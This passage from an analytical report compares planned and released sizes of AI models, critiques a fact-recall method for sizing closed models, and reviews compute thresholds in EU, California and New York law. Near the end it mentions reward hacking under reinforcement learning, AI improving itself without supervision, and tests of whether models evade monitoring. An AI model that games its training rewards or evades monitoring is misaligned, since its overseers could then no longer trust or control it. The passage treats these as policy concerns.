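| Marin 8B and 32B | Launch configuration | 8 and 32 billion | 8 and 32 billion | 1 | No date given |
| Marin 535B | Launch configuration | 535 billion | 535 billion | 1 | 26 days early |
| Grok 4.5 | Launch configuration | 1.5 trillion | 1.5 trillion | 1 | 44 days late |
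| Grok 4.7 | Launch configuration | 2.1 trillion | 2.1 trillion | 1 | 24 days late |

Eight more plans have no ratio. The next table counts them by kind.

| Kind of planned figure | Plans with a ratio | Ratios | Plans without a ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside guess | 6 | 0.005 to 6, median 0.08 | None |
| Leak | 1 | 0.018 | Claude-next, Olympus, MAI-1 |
| Announced target | 3 | 0.11 to 10 | Inflection's next models, Claude 3.5 Opus |
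| Internal design, disclosed later | 2 | 0.95 and 1.5 | None |
| Launch configuration | 8 | All 1 | Behemoth, Grok 4.4, Grok 5 |

Outside guesses were usually much too high. Four of the six were more than ten times too high, mostly because the guessers extended a trend that OpenAI had stopped following. Announced targets were sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Leaks have the worst ratio, but it comes from a single case, a secondhand remark about a model OpenAI had not begun to train.

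None of the eleven launch configurations changed size, because a developer who wants a different parameter count generally has to start the run over. Eight of them led to a release, those for Behemoth and Grok 4.4 apparently did not, and Grok 5 was still pending in early December 2026.

### Why the table gives no true rate

These rows can't be used to estimate how often plans change. Four of the eight plans without a ratio ended with no model, and three others may have led to models whose comparable figures the developers kept private. If developers mostly dropped large and difficult models, such as Behemoth and Claude 3.5 Opus, the rows with ratios understate how much plans change.

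Developers also choose what to announce. BigScience and Marin published their plans because openness was the purpose of their projects. Arcee disclosed its original plan for 420 billion parameters only once it had a finished model to present. Leaks depend more on what is newsworthy, so a rumour of 100 trillion parameters is more likely to spread than a rumour that the next model will be about the size of the last one.

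The eight unchanged launch configurations come from four developers, so they amount to fewer than eight independent cases. If a third of launch configurations changed size, eight independent ones would all stay the same about 4% of the time, but four would do so about 20% of the time. Costa found the same weakness on a larger scale in the August 2026 audit of public evidence on AI progress. Of the audit's 71 substantive measurements, 52 came from METR's programme, and by a standard index of concentration the whole set was equivalent to fewer than two equally sized sources.

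In the audit, 19 of the 27 closed systems have no figure for training compute, including every closed 2026 release that Costa selected. The audit is a sample, and Costa lists four known systems that it leaves out. Even so, if a closed 2026 model's compute leaked accurately, there would usually be no released figure to compare it with.

According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), reported parameter counts have stayed near 1 trillion for three years, while training compute, which outsiders can estimate, kept rising. The flat trend probably reflects which companies still report parameter counts more than it reflects actual model size, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish them for several of their biggest models.

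None of these sources compares planned figures with released ones. Epoch AI tracks more than 3,500 models but adds them around or after release. The closest thing to a register of plans is *Models Table*, a public list of more than 700 language models, including some not yet released. A version from before GPT-6's release gave 1.2 trillion parameters for DeepSeek-R2, and 2 trillion each for Google's Gemini Ultra and for AuroraGPT, a project of Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. Saving a copy of that list each month and later adding the released sizes would provide much of the missing data. Research on forecasting human-level AI has a similar gap. In a RAND review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write that the field "lacks resolved forecasts for calibration".

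### How uncertain the released figures are

Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes Epoch AI's figures, separates compute that developers reported from compute that Epoch AI estimated. Each model has one confidence label, which applies to the least certain of its compute, parameter count and dataset size.

The uncertainty matters a lot for some of the ratios. Epoch AI's list of the largest models labels GPT-4's compute estimate "low-precision". If that estimate is accurate only to within a factor of 10, the six-month compute trend's drift ratio of 1.3 could be anything from 0.13 to 13. Feldman's figure was 56 times the leaked total, so it would still be too high even if the leak were off by a factor of 31, the widest range among the confidence labels. GPT-5's ratio of 0.02 would also stay below 1 after an error that large.

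The ratio between a planned and a released figure combines the errors in both. Suppose each figure is accurate to within a factor of 3, and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The ratio is then accurate only to within a factor of 3^√2, or about 4.7. If each figure is accurate to within a factor of 10, the ratio can be off by a factor of about 26 even if the developer never changed the plan.

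Epoch AI tested its least direct method, which infers compute from benchmark scores, on models whose compute was known. It estimated 4.6 × 10^24 FLOPs for DeepSeek-V2, which used 1.0 × 10^24, and 2.6 × 10^25 for Llama 3 405B, which used 3.8 × 10^25. The 90% interval for the size of the error was a factor of 1.1 to 5. The method tends to overestimate compute for models trained unusually efficiently, because higher scores raise the estimate even when they come from efficiency.

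### Sizing a closed model by what it remembers

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) introduced a new way to estimate the size of closed models from how many obscure facts they know. Li reasons that a model can work out the answer to a mathematics problem but has to store a fact such as the year an obscure university opened. Earlier research puts storage capacity at roughly 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so a model that knows more obscure facts should have more parameters. The method drew wide attention in 2026, largely because it estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters.

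Li wrote 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity, from national capitals to the research fields of little-cited computer scientists. Six models of increasing size set the tiers, and a question belongs to the tier of the smallest model that gets it right. Li then tested open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) of known size and fitted a straight line:

score = a + b × log₁₀(parameters in billions)

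To estimate a closed model's size, Li put its score into the formula and solved for the number of parameters. In the first version, a was 0.132 and b was 0.147, so a score of about 0.72 gives 9.7 trillion parameters. Because the scale is logarithmic, a score that is one percentage point too high raises the estimate by 17%, and one that is five points too high more than doubles it.

In *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"*, Benjamin and Lawrence reran the code and found two important faults. The first was in the scoring. Wrong answers lost a point, so a small model that guessed freely could average below zero on the hard tiers. According to the original paper, these negative averages were kept, but the code raised them to zero. Models under a billion parameters scored about 0.05 with this floor and about −0.39 without it, while large models' scores hardly changed. The floor therefore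 made the fitted line too flat, which inflated the parameter estimates for high-scoring models.

The second fault was in the questions. Benjamin and Lawrence flagged 131 of the 1,400 as ambiguous or wrong. A quarter of the questions about researchers used a name shared by at least two established computer scientists. One question asked which country Cape Simpson is in and accepted only Greenland, although there are also Cape Simpsons in Alaska and Antarctica. With both faults corrected, the estimate for GPT-5.5 was about 1.5 trillion parameters. Benjamin and Lawrence take the change as evidence that the estimates depend too heavily on choices of method, and they don't offer the new figure as the true size.

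Li's revised version no longer penalises wrong answers, leaves out 89 flawed questions and reports ranges.

| Version | Wrong answers | Questions | GPT-5.5 estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, first version | Minus one point, tier average never below zero | 1,400 | 9.7 trillion | About 3 to 29 trillion |
| Benjamin and Lawrence | Minus one point, no floor | 1,269 | 1.5 trillion | About 0.3 to 9 trillion |
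| Li, revised | No penalty | 1,311 | 4.7 trillion | 1.5 to 15.1 trillion |

The three estimates differ by a factor of 6.5, and OpenAI has not published the actual number. The revised method does better on models of known size. When Li left each open-weight model out of the fit and predicted its size, the typical error was a factor of 1.5, and 86% of the predictions were within a factor of 3. But only two of the models used to fit the line have more than about a trillion parameters, so the estimates for the largest closed models are extrapolations.

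Refusals also lower the estimates, because a model trained to say that it doesn't know scores lower than one that guesses. The estimate is 236 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.8 and well over a trillion for Claude Opus 4.6, a drop Li attributes to more frequent refusals. Li treats the figures for such models as lower bounds.

Benjamin and Lawrence accept that scores on obscure facts rise steadily with model size. For mixture-of-experts models, the scores follow total parameters better than active ones, so the method is a useful complement to prices and speeds, which mostly reflect active parameters. It could have been used to show that a claim as far off as Feldman's was wrong, but it isn't precise enough to determine whether Grok 4 has 1.7 or 3 trillion parameters. Li's estimate is 2.0 trillion, with a range from 0.6 to 6.3 trillion. Grok 3 scores within 0.2 points of Grok 4, which is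 consistent with Musk's statement that the two share a base model.

### Industry-wide forecasts

Some forecasts cover frontier models as a group rather than any one model. Epoch AI projected in 2024 that if training compute kept growing fourfold a year, the top models would pass 10^26 FLOPs that same year. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) assumed growth of 4.6 times a year and estimated how many models would pass 10^26 FLOPs, a threshold some regulators use. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) made a similar forecast through 2028.

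| Forecast | Value | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First run above 10^26 FLOPs (2024) | During 2024 | Grok 3, February 2025 |
| Yearly growth in frontier training compute (2025) | 4.6 times | 5 times since 2020 |
| Notable models above 10^26 FLOPs by January 2027 (2025) | About 30, scenarios from 10 to 80 | No full count |
| Models above 10^25 FLOPs by the end of 2028 (2025) | 165, range 103 to 306 | 33 by mid-2025 |
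| Models above 10^26 FLOPs by the end of 2028 (2025) | 81, range 45 to 148 | No full count |
| Yearly growth in spending on the largest run (2025) | About 3 times | Training costs up 3.5 times a year |

The first forecast missed by seven weeks, and Grok 3's seven-week delay against Musk's own schedule accounts for the whole miss. The forecast was also close on the amount of compute. If training compute grew fourfold each year from GPT-4's estimated level, it would reach 3 × 10^26 FLOPs in February 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 used 4.6 × 10^26, about 1.5 times as much. The same trend gives 5 × 10^26 for July 2025, which matches Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4.

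OpenAI released GPT-5 in the summer of 2025 with about a fortieth of the compute expected from the trend in its earlier models. The frontier trend continued because it follows the largest model from any company, and xAI had replaced OpenAI as the company with the largest model. The frontier trend should be steadier than any one company's plans as long as several companies can afford the largest runs.

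The newer growth figure, from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), is fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. It is a weak check on Epoch AI's 2025 forecast because most of those years had already passed when Epoch AI made the forecast. The past year is more informative. As late as September 2026, Epoch AI still named Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known run. Growth of 4.6 times a year from there would give about 2.9 × 10^27 FLOPs by the release of GPT-6 Astra, but that model's hardware suggests roughly 10^27 or a little less, about 0.3 times as much. Either growth slowed, or another developer has done a larger training run without disclosing it.

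The model counts are harder to check. Epoch AI's list of 33 models above 10^25 FLOPs stops in mid-2025 and names 22 more that might exceed that threshold. The median forecast was about ten models above 10^26 FLOPs by the start of 2026. At most four models released by then have an estimate that high (Grok 3, Grok 4, Claude Opus 4 and, judging by its hardware, GPT-4.5), and GPT-6 Astra followed in September. That looks closer to Epoch AI's conservative scenario than to the median. But Costa's audit shows that compute estimates are missing for the very models that would raise the count, so a low count is weak evidence of a bad forecast.

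The two sets of forecasts are at least consistent with each other. Epoch AI's median forecast rises from about 30 models above 10^26 FLOPs in January 2027 to 235 by 2030, which implies about 120 at the end of 2028. Kumar and Manning expected 81 by then, with a range that includes 120.

Developers seldom announce what a training run will cost, so there are few public plans to compare with spending forecasts. Hugging Face's *Compute and Competition in AI*, citing Epoch AI, reports that the average cost of training a notable model rose steadily from 2022 to 2026, and that several models cost more than $100 million to train in the last year. If GPT-4.5 cost between $200 million and $500 million, growth of 3.5 times a year would put a run in September 2026 at $1.3 billion to $3.4 billion. GPT-6 Astra, the largest known run of 2026, reportedly cost $500 million to $1 billion, which is below that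 trend. Its compute was also below trend.

Companies' total compute spending has grown more regularly. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's has risen about fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. But a company's budget is a poor predictor of the size of its next model, as Anthropic's 2026 runs showed.

Sarma and colleagues argue that compute trends have predictive value because they follow from the economics of hardware. The record for the frontier supports them. The trend was within a factor of 1.5 in 2025 and too high by a factor of about 3 in 2026, while most outside guesses about single models were off by more than a factor of ten. A launch configuration predicted the size of a particular model better than any trend did.

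## Legal thresholds that depend on planned compute

A training run's launch configuration can decide which laws its developer must follow. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 both apply above a set amount of training compute, and they count compute that a developer has planned but not yet used. If a run grows past a threshold, the developer takes on new legal duties partway through.

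| Rule | Threshold | Treatment of planned compute | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOPs | Developer must notify once it knows the run will cross | Duties since 2 August 2025, fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOPs | Intended compute counts once training has started | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same models as California | Probably the same as California | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
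| US executive order of 2023 | More than 10^26 FLOPs | Companies intending to train such a model had to report | Rescinded in January 2025 |
| US reporting rule proposed in 2024 | More than 10^26 FLOPs | Runs planned within the next six months | Never adopted |

### The EU's duty to notify

The AI Act places extra duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable models. These providers must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Regulators presume that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOPs belongs in this group, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which reproduces the law as it stood on 27 July 2026. According to the *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission, the EU's executive body, within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that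 it will.

A provider may therefore have to notify the European Commission before the model exists. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) state that companies allocate chips well before a large run, so they can estimate the total compute before pretraining starts. If the estimate is over the threshold, the provider should notify the Commission, giving the figure and the method used to estimate it. If it is under, the provider should keep checking actual and expected compute against the threshold throughout the model's life. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

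They also set out which compute to include:

| Compute | Counts towards 10^25 FLOPs? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and anything else that updates the parameters | Yes |
| Writing private synthetic data, including examples the developer throws away | Yes |
| Training other models whose parameters the developer merges into this one | Yes |
| Writing synthetic data that is publicly available | No |
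| Training a teacher model for distillation | No |
| Training a reward model | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
| Experiments that only teach the staff something | No |
| Arithmetic that chips repeat to save memory | No |

By this count, GPT-5's total would include the compute GPT-4.5 used to generate any private training text for it, but not the compute used to train GPT-4.5. The last row would exclude the repeated calculations that probably inflate OPT-175B's published figure.

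The Commission accepts any estimation method that the provider believes is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A provider that estimates 7.7 × 10^24 FLOPs could therefore reach 10^25 and still be within the allowed error. Outsiders would struggle to meet this standard, since Erben and colleagues found that hardware and parameter methods usually agree only to within a factor of two after a run. A developer knows its own utilisation and token count, so its estimate should be more accurate, at least for pretraining.

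DeepSeek-V4-Pro is close to the threshold of 10^25 FLOPs. The rule of 6 gives 9.7 × 10^24 FLOPs for its pretraining, so post-training that used just over 3% as much compute would take it past the threshold. Counting attention operations might be enough by itself, because they added about 6% to the count for Llama 3.1 405B. The Commission's version of the rule of 6 uses total parameters and is meant for dense models, so it would greatly overstate the compute of a mixture-of-experts model like this one.

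A provider whose model is over the threshold can argue that the model is not among the most advanced, and may support this with benchmark scores forecast by scaling up from smaller models. Developers can forecast loss well this way, but benchmark scores much less reliably. The provider has to comply while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission can also designate a model under the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

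According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests to developers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. The notifications could eventually give the office planned compute figures, which outsiders lack, to compare with the finished models.

### California and New York

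SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes as developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOPs. The definition counts compute that the developer intends to use as well as compute already used, so a company can come under the law on the first day of a run. Plans for a run that never starts don't count, so neither Inflection's 2023 talk of models 100 times larger than the frontier nor a leaked plan would have been enough.

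Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) adds that the total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A company that pretrains a model with 9.5 × 10^25 FLOPs would cross the threshold after another 5 × 10^24 FLOPs of reinforcement learning, even months after release. Orrick's summary doesn't mention synthetic data or teacher models, so whether the compute used for them counts is less clear than in the EU.

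The law requires covered developers to publish safety information and report critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) notes that California's Attorney General enforces the law through civil penalties. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties.

*SB 1047*, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have treated a covered model fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOPs as a new covered model. When one company modifies another's model, the EU instead uses a proportional threshold, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* puts at a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOPs.

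New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and its final version on 27 March 2026. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version covers the same models as California's law. The original bill had required both 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute costs, so a run of that size could have fallen outside it as chips improved. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOPs costs about $140 million on H100s at $2 per chip-hour, but roughly $70 million to $97 million on GB200 chips at $2.50 to $3.50 per chip-hour, which is below the original bill's cost threshold.

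New York's Department of Financial Services will write rules under the act and enforce it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The federal government may challenge both states' laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an executive order of 11 December 2025 in which President Trump directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that interfere with a light-touch national standard. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so both acts stand unless a court or Congress overrides them.

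### The former federal rules

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 brought a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs into American policy, requiring companies to tell the federal government about models trained with more than that and about plans to train them. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring companies to report every quarter on any run above 10^26 FLOPs that was under way or planned to begin within six months. Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, and the department never adopted the rule.

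A developer's plans are still approximate six months before a run, so the reports would probably have been approximate too, and some would have described runs that never happened. California's law avoids much of this problem because it applies only once training begins.

### A run near the threshold

Suppose a developer starts a training run planned at 8 × 10^25 FLOPs in a state whose law applies above 10^26. The law doesn't cover the developer at that point. During post-training, the model responds well to reinforcement learning, so the developer adds more of it. Once total compute has grown by more than a quarter, the law covers the developer, even though the parameter count and pretraining haven't changed.

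A run with planned compute C can grow by a fraction T/C − 1 before crossing a threshold T. The next table shows this margin for several plans, along with the extra days it would add to a 90-day run at constant speed. The last two columns give the estimated chance that a run will cross by accident, assuming that runs are as likely to end above plan as below it, that the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and that 90% of runs finish within a factor of 1.3 or 2 of the plan.

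| Planned compute (FLOPs) | Growth before crossing | Extra days | Chance of crossing (factor of 1.3) | Chance of crossing (factor of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^25 | 100% | 90 | Almost none | 5% |
| 7 × 10^25 | 43% | 39 | 1% | 20% |
| 8 × 10^25 | 25% | 23 | 8% | 30% |
| 9 × 10^25 | 11% | 10 | 25% | 40% |
| 9.5 × 10^25 | 5% | 5 | 37% | 45% |

BLOOM used almost exactly as much compute as planned, so the factor of 1.3 is generous for a pretraining run with a fixed allocation of chips. The factor of 2 is more realistic when the plan covers only pretraining and the developer hasn't decided how much reinforcement learning to do. If post-training takes a third as much compute as pretraining, a model planned with more than 7.5 × 10^25 FLOPs of pretraining will cross the 10^26 threshold. If post-training takes as much compute as pretraining, the same is true above 5 × 10^25 FLOPs.

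The table covers accidental drift, but a developer that wants to avoid the law can also track its total compute and stop at 9.9 × 10^25 FLOPs, or move compute into work that doesn't count. Under the EU's rules, for example, a company could spend 10^26 FLOPs on a teacher model that it keeps in-house and 9 × 10^24 on the student that it sells. Whether the teacher would need its own notification depends on whether the company has placed it on the EU market. Under the Commission's FAQ, that includes using a model for internal processes that are essential to a product or service, which may or may not cover a teacher.

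### Arguments for and against compute thresholds

Regulators favor compute mainly because developers can estimate it before training, from the number of chips and the length of the run. Benchmarks and safety tests need a trained model. The Commission also values compute because it combines model size and the amount of training data in a single number, though it calls the measure an imperfect proxy for capability.

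Compute is also fairly easy to check, because a regulator can compare the reported total with the developer's chips and electricity use. A 100-day run of 10^26 FLOPs takes about 29,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, which are hard to hide. This is less true at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOPs, where a run of the same length takes about 1,160 GB200 chips, or 16 racks.

The main argument against these thresholds is that compute is a poor guide to which of two recent models is more capable. If SB 53 had applied in 2025, it would probably have covered GPT-4.5, which was trained with about 2.1 × 10^26 FLOPs, but not the more capable GPT-5, which was trained with an estimated 5 × 10^25. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 also used less than 10^26 FLOPs.

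Better pretraining methods cause the same problem. Magic matched the loss of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's base model with about one-fiftieth of the compute, roughly 2 × 10^23 FLOPs. That is far below the EU's threshold for systemic risk and only about twice the 10^23 FLOPs above which the Commission generally treats a language model as general-purpose.

A fixed threshold also catches more models each year, including many that are no longer advanced. Epoch AI had counted 33 models above 10^25 FLOPs by mid-2025. The AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but it was still 10^25 in July 2026. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the figure but that it had not committed to doing so. California's Department of Technology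 must advise the legislature every year on whether to change the definitions.

These objections have different remedies. Raising the threshold would exclude older models but miss more of the efficient new ones, and lowering it would do the reverse. The European Commission can address part of the problem by designating individual models, but only after it learns of them.

### Pretraining loss as a shared limit

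When Pachocki published OpenAI's losses in late 2026, he proposed that developers also use pretraining loss to set common safety limits. IT之家 describes the aim as a speed limit for the industry, to guard against AI systems improving themselves without supervision. A loss limit has a clear advantage over a compute limit because it would still apply to a developer that used a more efficient recipe to reach the same loss with 50 times less compute. TheZvi quotes a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, who preferred loss for this reason, since much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from efficiency.

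Anthropic's Kaplan objected that developers could game such a limit and that it would miss gains from reinforcement learning, so it would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. He also warned that it could push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed tasks can teach a model to seek high scores instead of doing what its developers want. That would make the limit counterproductive, but how strongly developers would respond is uncertain.

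Loss is also harder to use before a run starts. At the rate OpenAI's loss fell between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, a 1% error in forecasting a loss near 0.8 is equivalent to a compute estimate that is off by a factor of 1.7, well outside the EU's 30% margin. A developer would often not know whether a run would reach the limit until it was well under way. The developer could then stop training, which is an advantage if the aim is to limit the model, not just to decide who must file a notice.

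Regulators would also need a common test, because most developers lack the access Microsoft had to OpenAI's test data. Suleyman suggested reporting bits per byte and creating new test sets for wider comparisons. Somebody would have to keep those sets secret, because a developer that trained on them could report a low loss without having a better model.

Kaplan instead suggested combining capability benchmarks after training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, records of how much AI speeds up research, outside auditors based at the company, and a delay before the company uses a new model internally to build its successor. The benchmarks and evasion tests measure capability more directly than compute or loss does. But they need a trained model, so they can't replace a compute estimate in a law whose duties begin before training.
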